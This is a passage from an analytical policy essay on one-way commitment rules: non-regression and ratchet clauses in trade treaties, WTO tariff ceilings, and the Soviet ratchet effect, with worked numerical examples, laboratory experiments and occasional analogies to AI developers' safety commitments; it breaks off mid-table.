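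The dates do not allow a clean comparison of pledges made before and after the duty existed. Governments wrote their first pledges before they adopted the Paris Agreement, but they had already agreed in Lima in 2014 that each pledge would go beyond the country's existing commitments, so they knew that the next round would probably bring the same demand.

Many governments have also made the opposite mistake of promising more than they are on course to deliver. Rogelj notes that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The agreement gives them little reason to be careful, since a country faces no penalty for missing a target and can lower one without losing any rights under the treaty. A one-way rule with real penalties would give governments, or AI developers, a stronger motive than the Paris Agreement does to promise less. The agreement's record is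 therefore not enough to predict how they would respond to such a rule, which researchers have tested more directly in models and laboratory experiments.

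## Trade agreements that forbid lowering labour and environmental standards

Many trade agreements forbid their members to weaken labour or environmental protections in ways that affect trade. These clauses first appeared in American agreements in the early 2000s, and the European Union now uses them too. Governments agree to them because each fears that the others will attract business by lowering their standards. But it is difficult to prove that a failure to enforce these protections affected trade. The United States lost the main case, against Guatemala, because it did not prove this, even though the arbitrators found that Guatemala had not enforced its labour laws.

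### The race to the bottom

Suppose countries A and B sell similar goods and both have strict factory safety rules. By preventing injuries and illness, the rules are worth €4 billion a year to each country's people. They also raise firms' costs, so if only one country drops its rules, its firms take €6 billion of business a year from the other country. If both drop them, neither gains any business. The yearly totals, in billions of euros, are:

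| | B keeps its rules | B drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −2, B: 6 |
| **A drops its rules** | A: 6, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B keeps its rules, A gets 6 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. If B drops its rules, A gets 0 by dropping its own and −2 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping its rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 0, when each would have had 4 if both had kept their rules. This outcome is often called a race to the bottom.

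The result depends on the amounts assumed. If undercutting brought in only €3 billion, a country that dropped its rules alone would end up with €3 billion instead of €4 billion, so neither country would have a reason to undercut the other first. The danger of undercutting is greatest where firms compete closely and the rules are expensive to follow.

A promise by A alone would expose it to a loss of €2 billion if B dropped its rules. Under a mutual promise, A accepts a limit because B accepts the same one, and both can keep their €4 billion. Each would still gain by cheating, so the promise needs a penalty. In this example, if every breach is penalised, a penalty of more than €2 billion makes keeping the rules the better choice, whatever the other country does. If only one breach in four is penalised, the penalty must exceed €8 billion.

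### The UK's agreement with the European Union

When the UK left the EU, European governments worried that the UK would lower its standards to undercut their firms. The two sides therefore included rules on a "level playing field" in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020. *What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers' rights?* (2022), by the British think tank IPPR, describes the rules' aim as preventing either side from gaining an unfair competitive advantage.

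In the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 387 covers labour and social standards, and Article 391 covers the environment and climate. Neither side may "weaken or reduce, in a manner affecting trade or investment", its protections below their level on 31 December 2020, including by failing to enforce its laws effectively. A government that kept a ban but issued no fines, as the Brussels region did with older cars, could therefore breach the agreement if this affected trade or investment.

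The baseline does not rise when a country improves its standards, so the EU or the UK can withdraw protections it added after 2020. Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the EU's climate baseline as its old target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030. The EU has since raised that target to 55%, but Article 391 would not stop it from returning to 40%. According to Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, the labour chapter excludes social security and pensions, so it would not cover pension cuts like those in Greece.

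If consultations fail, either side can ask a panel of experts to decide whether the other has broken these rules. *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU-UK TCA* (Ortino, 2022), a study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, concluded that even a single breach could support a case if the complainant proved an effect on trade or investment. The losing side does not have to follow the panel's particular recommendations. But if it leaves the breach in place, the other side can suspend trade benefits, for example by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm it has suffered.

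That cap may make the penalty too weak. In the example above, a country that drops its rules takes €6 billion from its rival, so the rival could impose a penalty of at most €6 billion. If only one breach in four led to a penalty, the expected cost would be €1.5 billion, less than the €2 billion gained by cheating.

### Rebalancing when standards drift apart

A non-regression rule does not help a country that raises its standards while its neighbour leaves its own unchanged. If the EU required steelworks to install expensive filters and the UK kept its 2020 rules, the UK would not have weakened its standards, but its steelmakers would have an advantage.

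Article 411 allows either side to take "rebalancing measures" in this situation if significant differences in labour, environmental, climate or subsidy rules materially affect trade or investment. That side needs reliable evidence, and its measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate. The EU would probably put a tariff on British steel, but it would first have to notify and consult the UK. The UK could then take the matter to arbitrators, who have 30 days to rule.

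This mechanism could make governments less afraid to raise their standards, since they would have some protection against a neighbour that did not follow. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals addresses the same worry by letting the company relax its own requirements, whereas rebalancing leaves the higher standard in place. But rebalancing can penalise a country that has kept all its promises. Also, if either side uses it often, or keeps a rebalancing measure in place for a year, either can demand a review that may end with one of them terminating the trade part of the treaty.

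Neither side appears to have used the non-regression or rebalancing procedures by late 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records only one formal dispute in 2025, over a UK measure that increased environmental protection. The UK had banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat, and a tribunal ruled that it had not given due regard to proportionality when it closed English waters. The UK then reconsidered the closure using updated scientific evidence, and the Commission decided not to seek a further review.

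The two governments were slow to prepare for a non-regression case. The Trade Specialised Committee on Level Playing Field did not establish the list of experts who could serve on a panel until 30 June 2026, five and a half years after the baseline date (*Decision No 1/2026 of the Trade Specialised Committee*, 2026).

The EU did raise a possible breach in October 2023, over a British law that let employers require some staff to work during strikes. The UK replied that the law did not affect trade or investment. The EU would have struggled to prove that it did, because the law applied to services such as hospitals, schools, fire brigades and border security, which rarely compete with European firms. The UK later repealed the law, and no panel considered the issue.

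We cannot tell whether the clauses have deterred anyone, because there would also have been no cases if neither government had ever planned large cuts to labour or environmental standards. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement Governance Document* (2026) reports that both sides consider the agreement to be "broadly functioning as expected".

### The United States against Guatemala

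Arbitrators did rule on a similar clause in CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. The United States requested arbitration in 2011, but the two governments repeatedly suspended the case while they negotiated. The arbitrators ruled in June 2017, nine years after the complaint. According to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, a critique by the American labour-rights group ILRF, this was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement.

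As the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) explained, the United States had to prove all of the following:

- Guatemala failed to enforce its labour laws effectively.
- It did so through "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction".
- The failure affected trade between members of the agreement.
- It occurred after the agreement took effect.

The United States proved that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws for 74 workers at eight worksites. Employers had dismissed the workers while they were trying to bargain collectively. Guatemalan courts ordered the employers to reinstate and compensate the workers, but then failed to enforce the orders, in one case for six years.

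Guatemala argued that the United States had to show a change in prices or trade flows to prove an effect on trade. The panel disagreed, because an employer can keep its savings as profit, and exchange rates or the cost of materials can hide any effect on prices. Competitors in other countries might also cut wages to keep their market share, in which case trade flows would hardly change. In the two-country example, this is the outcome where both countries drop their rules. Each loses €4 billion of protection, but neither gains business, so the loss would not appear in trade statistics.

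The United States argued that any failure that lowered an exporter's labour costs affected trade. The panel rejected this too, because it would have made the words about trade almost meaningless. Under the panel's test, which fell between the two positions, the failure had to give "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the members. The complainant did not have to show that the government intended the advantage, or calculate its size.

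This sounds like a fairly low bar, but the United States cleared it for only one of the eight employers:

| Employer | Failure the panel found | Why it did or did not find an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four port companies | Courts did not enforce reinstatement orders | No evidence that exporters benefited from lower costs |
| Avandia (clothing) | Seven of nine dismissed union leaders still had no job there nine months later | Advantage found, because the dismissals removed the union's whole leadership |
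| Fribo (clothing) | 15 workers waited over three months for reinstatement, and seven did not get their back pay | No evidence of how this affected union organising |
| Alianza (clothing) | One worker not reinstated | Too little to show that it weakened the workforce's bargaining power |
| Solesa (rubber) | Two workers not reinstated | No adequate proof that Solesa exported to other members |

The port companies did not compete with foreign firms, so the United States had to show that the companies passed their savings on to exporters. It had no figures on what exporters paid for loading or how much loading affected their total costs. A quasi-governmental body also stood between the port companies and their customers, so the panel could not assume that competition had forced prices down.

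The United States lost its first claim because it did not prove that a sustained or recurring course of inaction had affected trade. The panel was unsure whether failures at eight worksites over about five years amounted to a recurring course of inaction, but assumed for the sake of argument that they did. It found no proof that those failures, taken together, had affected trade. The failure at Avandia did affect trade, but a single case was not recurring, and the panel lacked evidence that the court's inaction there was sustained. A second claim, about poor labour inspections, failed because the United States had not proved a recurring pattern by the date it requested arbitration.

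The American lawyers were partly to blame for this. They offered over 2,700 pages of evidence about Solesa after the hearing, and the panel refused to admit it. The panel also suggested that they could have used testimony from organisers or workers about how the dismissals had affected their union, which would have been much easier to obtain than company accounts. But the firms that had gained from the failures held much of the best evidence, and the panel had no power to make employers disclose their costs.

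Lawyers writing for ILRF also objected that two of the three arbitrators were trade lawyers with no experience of labour issues. Different arbitrators might have been more willing to infer an advantage from the dismissals, but they would still have had to give some meaning to the words about trade.

### The European Union against South Korea

The EU had more success against South Korea, using a clause that did not require an effect on trade. In their trade agreement, both sides "commit to respecting, promoting and realising" fundamental labour rights, including freedom of association (the right to form and join unions). Korea argued that the EU could complain only about trade-related aspects of labour. In January 2021, a panel of experts rejected this argument and found that Korea had breached the agreement, as IISD's *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021)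 explains. The decision took about eighteen months from the EU's request for a panel in July 2019, compared with almost six years in the Guatemala case.

*Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite* says that the panel "confounded expectations" by hearing the case regardless of any impact on trade. But the EU did not win its complaint that Korea had not done enough to ratify the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, the panel recognised that Korea had made continued efforts to ratify them.

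The EU could not have imposed trade sanctions if Korea had ignored the ruling, but Korea ratified three ILO conventions. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* attributes the ratifications to the dispute, though the panel's finding about Korea's earlier efforts suggests that Korea might eventually have ratified the conventions anyway.

The Korean clause set a fixed minimum, so the EU only had to show that Korean law fell short of the promised rights, not that Korea had lowered its standards. This makes the ruling a poor guide to non-regression clauses like Articles 387 and 391, which expressly require an effect on trade or investment. But the UK's agreement with the EU also contains commitments to fundamental labour rights based on ILO conventions, which a future complainant may find easier to use.

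### Should a breach depend on competitive harm?

The trade condition is defensible because governments sign these clauses to stop undercutting, and few would let a trading partner challenge every change to their domestic law. If a country relaxes a rule that affects only its own schools, its partner's firms lose nothing.

The record so far is discouraging, though short. The one complainant to test the condition thoroughly obtained no remedy for 74 workers, even though it proved that courts had failed them. The condition also makes enforcement less likely, and in the two-country example a low chance of enforcement requires a much larger penalty. One solution is to change who must prove the effect. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a panel presumes that a labour violation affects trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise.

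The condition would be even less suitable for AI safety commitments. If a developer stopped testing its models for dangerous biological knowledge, a rival would have to show that this gave the developer an advantage, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Stopping the tests could also endanger the public without winning the developer any customers.

A mutual promise could still help developers that would keep a safeguard if they knew their competitors would too. They would need someone to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the promise. Trading partners can withdraw benefits from each other, but AI companies usually have none to withdraw, so a regulator or a contract would have to provide the penalty. The promise would also bind only those who joined. If a third country in the example kept undercutting A and B, the two countries might lose so much business that their agreement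 collapsed.

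## Treaties that lock in market opening, and tariff ceilings set high

A ratchet clause in a trade treaty can stop a government from reversing a voluntary opening of its market. Tariff commitments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) are looser. Each country promises not to exceed a maximum tariff but can raise or lower its tariffs freely below it. Many countries have set maximums several times higher than the tariffs they charge.

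### How a ratchet clause works

CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, requires each side to treat the other's investors at least as well as its own. Most governments already have laws that break this rule, such as limits on foreign ownership, so the treaty lets them list exceptions. Article 8.15, in Global Affairs Canada's copy of the text, provides for two lists:

- **Annex I** is for existing laws that a government wants to keep. It may renew or amend them, but no amendment may make a law less compatible with the treaty than it was "immediately before the amendment".
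- **Annex II** is for whole sectors or activities. There, a government may keep its old restrictions and add new ones.

The words "immediately before the amendment" create the ratchet, because the baseline moves each time the government opens its market further. If the clause compared each amendment with the law as it stood when the treaty took effect, the government could undo any later opening. Trade lawyers call that weaker rule a standstill, which differs from the Belgian standstill obligation.

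Article 9.12 of Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* has almost the same wording. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries including Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, incorporates this article.

Suppose a state caps foreign ownership of courier firms at 49% when it signs such a treaty. It later raises the cap to 74% to attract investment, then decides that this was too generous and wants to lower it to 60%.

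| How the treaty treats the cap | Baseline after the rise to 74% | Can the state choose 60%? | Lowest cap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill only | 49% | Yes | 49% |
| Annex I, with the ratchet clause | 74% | No | 74% |
| Annex II | None | Yes | 0% |

Under the ratchet clause, the state may not choose 60%, even though that is more open than it promised when it signed. Without the clause, it could go back to 49%.

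Annex II leaves states the most freedom, but it still protects existing investors. If a foreign company acquired 70% of a courier firm while the foreign ownership cap was 74%, the state could apply a 60% cap to future buyers, but it could not force that company to sell shares on the basis of its nationality.

The clause makes no exception for experiments. A state could try writing an expiry date into the law that raises the cap, but it is unclear from the text whether returning to 49% would then count as an amendment.

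Investors can enforce some of these obligations themselves. Under the Pacific text, an investor who loses money because of a breach can take the government to arbitration. The workers in the Guatemala case had to rely on the United States to bring a claim. CETA gives investors a narrower right to sue, which covers discrimination against their existing businesses but not barriers to buying new ones.

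### How governments protect themselves

Governments rely mainly on Annex II. Both treaties use a negative list, so every sector is open unless a government lists it, as Asian Trade Centre's *TPP First Impressions* (2015) explains. A government that forgets a sector, or does not foresee a new industry, cannot just add it later. Under the Pacific text, any change to the lists requires a formal treaty amendment. Cautious negotiators therefore have a reason to list sensitive sectors broadly, including ones they have no current plans to restrict.

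Some activities need no listing. Both treaties exempt existing measures by local governments from these rules, and largely exempt subsidies and government purchasing.

Governments can also negotiate for more time before their commitments are locked in. Vietnam obtained a three-year delay before the CPTPP's ratchet clause applied to it. Under a separate agreement between Southeast Asian countries, Australia and New Zealand, Vietnam may add, withdraw or modify reservations on one of its lists for 24 months after the list takes effect, according to ASEAN's *Annex 3* (2024).

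A country can also promise a limited opening. Vietnam's CPTPP schedule, in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018), caps foreign ownership of electronic games businesses at 49% but commits Vietnam to allow 51% within two years. Investors then know what to expect, and the government can choose the size of the step before the ratchet applies.

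### Does the clause discourage trial openings?

A government may avoid trying a reform that it could not reverse, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. The best available evidence is a warning issued in Vietnam in May 2022, four months after the ratchet clause began to apply there. *Lưu ý nguyên tắc Ratchet* (2022), from the Ministry of Industry and Trade, told other ministries and provincial authorities to take care when they changed laws or issued licences.

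The ministry read the clause as covering market opening in practice as well as in law, such as a single licence granted on better terms than the country had promised. On this reading, a provincial official who approved one unusually generous investment might limit what the whole country could do later. The letter shows that the government wanted officials to be careful, but it does not identify any reform or licence that they abandoned as a result.

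The clause may also encourage some reforms. A government that wants foreign companies to build expensive factories may welcome a rule that stops its successors from changing the terms. So if researchers found fewer market openings in sectors with a ratchet clause, they would still need to check whether those openings attracted more investment.

### Mexico's energy reversal

Mexico's 2013 reform opened its energy sector to private and foreign companies. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2020) notes that Mexico's Annex I to the CPTPP incorporates this reform. The USMCA, Mexico's agreement with the United States and Canada, refers to such earlier commitments, so American investors can also benefit from them.

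President Andrés Manuel López Obrador then tried to restore the dominance of CFE, the state electricity company. According to the Wilson Center, an American think tank, the main changes were that grid operators would take electricity from CFE ahead of cheaper private suppliers, CFE would no longer have to buy power through auctions, and the regulator could revoke permits that let companies supply themselves. It concluded that the changes violated several of Mexico's trade agreements.

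Mexico Business News reported that the president denied energy was an integral part of the USMCA. According to a paper from Mexico's Chamber of Deputies, Mexico considers control of energy policy part of its sovereignty, while its partners reply that it may not use that control to discriminate against their investors.

The United States asked for formal consultations and could have requested a panel of arbitrators 75 days later, but after fourteen months it had not done so, according to Mexico News Daily. Mexico went further with another reform in October 2024. The Mexican Institute for Competitiveness found that this reform conflicted with at least five USMCA chapters, including the one that contains the ratchet clause (Mexico Daily Post's *Energy counter-reform would cost Mexico dearly in the T-MEC* (2024)). The main law followed in March 2025.

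In 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA beyond 2036, which triggered annual reviews. OPIS's *USMCA Annual Reviews Put Mexico Energy Policies in U.S. Spotlight, Expert Says* reports that industry experts expect the reviews to keep Mexico's energy policies under scrutiny. The clause gave Mexico's partners an argument and some bargaining power, but it did not keep the sector open. Mexico might have closed the sector further without the clause, but that is hard to test.

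### Tariff ceilings at the WTO

A tariff binding is a WTO member's promise not to charge more than a set maximum tariff on a product. The tariff it charges is the applied tariff, and the difference between the bound and applied tariffs is the binding overhang. The averages below are for 2024 and come from WTO, ITC and UNCTAD's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025). The applied tariffs are the standard ones, which countries charge when no special trade agreement applies.

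| | Average ceiling (%) | Average applied tariff (%) | Share of products with a ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50.8 | 16.2 | 74.3 |
| Indonesia | 37.1 | 8.0 | 96.3 |
| Mexico | 36.2 | 7.4 | 100 |
| Brazil | 31.4 | 12.0 | 100 |
| Vietnam | 11.7 | 9.5 | 100 |
| China | 10.0 | 7.5 | 100 |
| European Union | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Nigeria | 120.5 | 12.0 | 19.7 |

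Brazil could more than double its average tariff without exceeding the ceilings it has promised, and Mexico could raise its average to almost five times the current level. Nigeria's figures are harder to compare because it has promised no ceiling for about four fifths of products.

A tariff ceiling does not fall when a country cuts its tariffs. India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry (2025) told parliament that the average industrial tariff had fallen from 13.5% in 2023 to 10.66% after the 2025 budget. India can reverse this cut as long as each tariff stays below its ceiling. Under a ratchet clause, the lower tariffs would have become the new limits.

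### Evasion or insurance?

The overhang, the gap between a country's tariff ceiling and the lower tariff it actually charges, looks like evasion because it lets governments claim to have made a commitment while giving up almost nothing. Some countries have similarly made climate pledges that allow more emissions than they expect to produce. When the WTO began in 1995, applied tariffs were below their ceilings for 69% of product categories. It would have been easy to ask each country to lower its ceilings to the tariffs it already charged.

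The more favourable reading is that governments want insurance. A country whose steel industry suddenly faces collapse may want to raise its tariff on steel for a few years. If it had promised never to exceed its current tariff, it would have to break the promise or let the industry fail. Knowing this, it might have refused to make the promise.

Ideally, a treaty would allow high tariffs only when a government was under real pressure. But other countries cannot observe that pressure directly, and every government would have a motive to exaggerate it. A ceiling avoids this problem because a government can raise tariffs up to it without proving that it is under pressure.

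Amador and Bagwell studied ceilings under these conditions and identified circumstances where a simple ceiling is better than any other rule restricting which tariffs a government may choose. Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015), in *Tariff binding and overhang*, built on this work to predict which countries should have high ceilings.

Their model uses three quantities:

- θ is the extra weight the government gives to the profits of domestic producers who compete with imports. It rises when those producers are in trouble or lobby hard, and other governments cannot see it.
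- ω is the country's market power. A large importer can force foreign sellers to lower their prices by buying less, so they bear part of the cost of its tariff.
- η measures how costly protection is for the country's own economy.

Acting alone, the government would choose a tariff of (ηω + θ)/(η − θ). The best tariff for the two countries together is lower, at θ/(η − θ), because it excludes the gain made at foreign sellers' expense.

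Suppose η is 2, and θ is 0 in calm years and 0.4 in years of pressure, which are equally common. The formulas give these results for a small importer and a large one:

| | Small importer (ω = 0.05) | Large importer (ω = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff it would choose in a calm year | 5% | 30% |
| Tariff it would choose under pressure | 31% | 63% |
| Best tariff for both countries, calm year | 0% | 0% |
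| Best tariff for both countries, under pressure | 25% | 25% |
| Best ceiling | 25% | 11% |

With a ceiling of 25%, the small importer charges 5% in calm years and 25% under pressure. It has an overhang of 20 percentage points half the time, but its trading partners lose little because it has hardly any reason to raise its tariff in calm years. The large importer would charge 25% every year if its ceiling allowed. The best ceiling for it is a compromise of 11%, which it always charges, so it has no overhang.

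### Do the data fit?

Beshkar and colleagues tested the model on tariffs from 108 WTO members in 2007, and the broad pattern fits. The United States, the EU and Japan had virtually no overhang, while the median country charged its maximum on only 5% of products. Countries that bought a larger share of world imports of a product tended to have a lower ceiling for it. The expected ceiling was about 4.4 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of import share than at the median.

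The insurance theory also predicts that countries with volatile politics will want higher ceilings. In most of the tests, these countries did have higher ceilings, along with larger overhangs. But the study measured volatility with a single instability score for each country. Among developing countries, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, which is a significant weakness because most of the overhang is in those countries.

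The theory also does not easily explain the ceilings of newer members. Beshkar and colleagues found that countries which joined after the WTO's creation had lower ceilings. China and Vietnam, which both joined later, have average ceilings about a third of Indonesia's or less, though they probably did not need that much less insurance. Existing members could demand low ceilings as a condition of entry, whereas founding members had more power to refuse them, so high ceilings partly reflect bargaining power.

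Lake and Linask (2015), in *Domestic political competition and binding overhang in developing countries*, report that applied tariffs in developing countries tend to rise in good economic times. They explain this by competition between lobbies, as exporters and industries that compete with imports gain and lose influence over the business cycle. This timing also does not fit a simple insurance story, in which governments keep room to raise tariffs in economic emergencies and so should raise them in recessions. It can still fit the model of Beshkar and colleagues, in which the pressure is political, but insurance against lobbying is harder to defend than insurance against a crisis.

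A treaty can provide flexibility without high ceilings by letting governments temporarily exceed a low ceiling if they can show a good reason. As Kuenzel (2019) summarises Beshkar and Bond's (2017) theory, countries should agree on low ceilings with temporary exceptions when outsiders can easily check the reasons, and on high ceilings when checking is hard. The theory predicts that countries with less overhang will use temporary protection more often, and Kuenzel found preliminary support for this in WTO data. For AI developers, the theory suggests strict commitments with an escape clause if an outside body can verify the grounds for using it, and looser commitments otherwise.

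### What a high ceiling still achieves

A tariff ceiling limits an exporter's risk even when it is well above the current tariff. A company deciding whether to build a factory to export to Brazil needs to know both today's tariff and how high it could go while the company is recovering its investment. If the ceiling is 30%, the factory may be worth building even in the worst case, but without a ceiling the company may decide not to take the risk.

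Several studies that Beshkar and colleagues cite find that ceilings help in this way. One shows that even a ceiling above the applied tariff can increase trade, because the lower risk persuades more firms to start exporting. Similarly, if an AI company tests its models monthly but promises only yearly tests, outsiders can plan on at least one test a year, provided the company keeps its promise.

### When a large member ignores its ceilings

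US tariffs were already close to their ceilings when the country began raising them in 2025. By that August, the average US tariff was at its highest level since the 1910s, according to WTO and IMF estimates (Trends MENA's *Average US tariffs now highest since 1910s* (2025)). On 24 July 2026, the average was 11.2%, with 27.2% on goods from China and 17.7% on goods from Brazil, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). These averages are weighted by imports, so they are not strictly comparable with the average US ceiling of 3.4%, but the weighting can explain at most a small part of the gap.

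WTO rules allow extra duties in some circumstances, so a tariff above its ceiling is not always a breach. But the Daily FT opinion column *Is India a ‘tariff king’?* describes the American tariffs as obvious violations of WTO commitments and the organisation as moribund.

The American case shows a problem with giving the tightest ceilings to the largest importers. In the example above, the large importer would like to charge 30% even in a calm year, but its ceiling holds it to 11%, so it has the most to gain from breaking its promise. Smaller countries may struggle to punish it because they depend on its market. The United States had also kept its tariffs at or near their ceilings for decades, so a long record of compliance did not guarantee that a country would keep complying.

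Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* (2025) reported in July 2025 that 74% of world trade still took place on the WTO's standard terms despite the increases. But exporters to the United States had lost the protection against sudden increases that had made the ceilings valuable.

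## Why people hold back when good results raise the next target

A country with high tariff ceilings can raise its tariffs later without breaking a promise. Soviet factory managers wanted similar leeway. If a factory beat its production plan, planners usually gave it a harder one the next year, so managers often produced less than they could. One-way rules could produce the same ratchet effect, because they also make today's achievement or promise the minimum for tomorrow.

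### Soviet factories

The American economist Joseph Berliner described the problem in his 1957 account of Soviet management. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) traces the term "ratchet principle" to that account. When a factory met or exceeded its target, the planners raised its targets for later years (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*).

The bonus system added to the problem. According to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, managers who missed the plan got no bonus, those who reached it got a large one, and those who exceeded it got only slightly more. Suppose a factory can make 110 tractors and its plan is 100. Making all 110 earns the manager a little extra this year but might raise next year's plan to 108. If a late steel delivery then limits output to 105, the manager gets no bonus, even though 105 would have earned one under the old plan.

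The Encyclopedia.com entry *Ratchet Effect* reports that managers tended to avoid exceeding their targets even when they could. They worried less about investing in new capacity, even though this also raised their targets, apparently because the increase was delayed. New capacity did not count as part of the factory until a state committee certified it, and by then the manager typically had another project under way.

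Economists have disagreed about how consistently planners raised targets after good results. David Granick concluded from Soviet statistics that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes his reading of the Soviet sources and adds East German data, which show that planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. Managers did not always hold back, either. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, modelled the Soviet bonus scheme and found that a manager usually does best by producing below capacity, but sometimes by producing at full capacity.

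### How much of a bonus survives

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the manager's problem mathematically. In a simple version, the manager earns a bonus of *b* for each unit above the target and loses *b* for each unit below it. The next target rises by a share λ of any excess and falls by the same share of any shortfall. The manager discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*.

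Suppose *b* is €100, λ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1. The manager makes one extra unit this year and then returns to normal output.

| | Rise in target (units) | Change in bonus | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | +€100 | +€100 |
| Year 2 | 0.5 | −€50 | −€45 |
| Year 3 | 0.25 | −€25 | −€21 |
| Year 4 | 0.125 | −€12.50 | −€9 |
| All later years | Shrinking towards 0 | −€12.50 | −€8 |
| Total | | €0 | +€17 |

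The manager eventually pays back the whole €100. The extra unit works like an interest-free loan, so the manager gains only from having the money early.

The general formula comes from adding up the later losses. The loss is *b*λ after one year, *b*λ(1 − λ) after two years, *b*λ(1 − λ)² after three, and so on. Discounting each loss and summing the series gives:

*b*λ/(1 + *r*) × [1 + (1 − λ)/(1 + *r*) + ((1 − λ)/(1 + *r*))² + …] = *b*λ/(*r* + λ)

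Subtracting this from the original bonus leaves *b* − *b*λ/(*r* + λ), which simplifies to *b* × *r*/(*r* + λ). With the numbers above, that is €100 × 0.1/0.6, or about €17, which is 17% of the official bonus rate. The manager will still produce an extra unit if the effort costs less than €17, but not if it costs €50, even though the planner nominally offers €100 for it.

Targets in this model can fall after a bad year. Suppose instead that the target always equals the factory's best result so far, with the same bonus and deduction. If the manager beats the record by one unit and then returns to the old level, he or she earns an extra €100 once and loses €100 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth €1,000 today, so the manager ends up €900 worse off.

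If the improvement lasts, the manager keeps the €100 and loses nothing later. The manager would therefore have to be more than 90% sure of sustaining the improvement before attempting it, even if it took no effort. A permanent target discourages experiments most, because nobody knows beforehand whether they will keep working.

### Hiding what a factory can do

In Weitzman's model, the manager knows in advance how results will change the target. But planners seldom commit to a formula, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, and instead decide what to demand after seeing the results. In the paper's two-year model, the manager knows how productive the factory is, but the planner has to infer it from output.

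Suppose the planner pays a factory €10 for each unit, which is what a unit is worth to the planner, and takes a fixed charge of €50 a year. An unproductive factory makes 10 units for €50 and just breaks even. A productive one can make 10 units for €25 or 20 units for €100. If it makes 20 in the first year, the planner realises that the factory can afford more and raises the charge to €100. If it makes only 10, the planner assumes it is unproductive and leaves the charge alone.

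| Productive factory's choice | Profit in year 1 | Charge in year 2 | Profit in year 2 | Total in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 20 units in both years | €50 | €100 | €0 | €50 |
| Make 10 units, then 20 | €25 | €50 | €50 | €70 |

Hiding costs the factory €25 in the first year but earns it €50 in the second, which is worth about €45 today. Society loses the 10 units the factory could have made.

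A planner who knows that factories may hide their productivity will not always believe that a low-output factory is unproductive. Freixas and colleagues show that productive factories may all hide, all reveal themselves, or hide only some of the time, depending on how the cost of hiding compares with the later gain. The planner can discourage hiding by paying more per unit in the first year. At €14 a unit, hiding would cost the factory €49, which is more than it could gain, but the planner would be paying more than the output is worth.

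Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator dealing with a firm whose efficiency could be anywhere within a range. They proved that no payment scheme would make every type of firm reveal its efficiency in the first period. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing now, because it stays close to its own best choice. It gains noticeably more later, when the regulator underestimates its efficiency. Since every type of firm can do this, they cannot all behave differently, so the regulator cannot tell them all apart.

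The problem disappears if the regulator can commit to the rules for both periods, offering the same scheme twice and ignoring what it learned in the first. Often it cannot commit, because one government cannot bind the next and nobody can write a contract for technologies that do not exist yet. Laffont and Tirole also repeat a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive. Their employer may have had no plan to demand more, but the workers had no guarantee that it wouldn't.

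### Experiments with workers

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested the theory in a laboratory game where firms could not see how able their workers were. Without competition, able workers held back substantially to avoid worse terms later. Competition almost eliminated this effect, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

Both results make sense. If firms compete for workers, an able worker can show their ability and leave if the employer then cuts the rate. If workers compete for jobs, one who pretends to be mediocre may lose the job to someone who doesn't. Gallier and Sturm also cite an experiment by Cardella and Depew on the ratchet effect, in which participants did actual work instead of choosing an effort level from a list.

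### Experiments where everyone shares the benefit

In the Soviet case, a superior raised the target. People can also hold back when nobody sets targets for them, if they fear being stuck with a generous contribution while others give little. Gallier and Sturm tested this with 340 participants at a German university, in groups of four. In each of five periods, each person received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to give to a common fund that benefited the whole group. A purely selfish player would give 15, but the group did best if everyone gave 90.

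Some groups could change their contributions freely. Under a "weak" ratchet, nobody could give less than in the previous period, and under a "strong" one, everybody had to give more. Each group played five separate games, and the ratchet started from zero in each. The table shows cooperation on a scale where 0% is the selfish contribution and 100% is the best one for the group.

| | Free choice | Weak ratchet | Strong ratchet |
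|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 49.4% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
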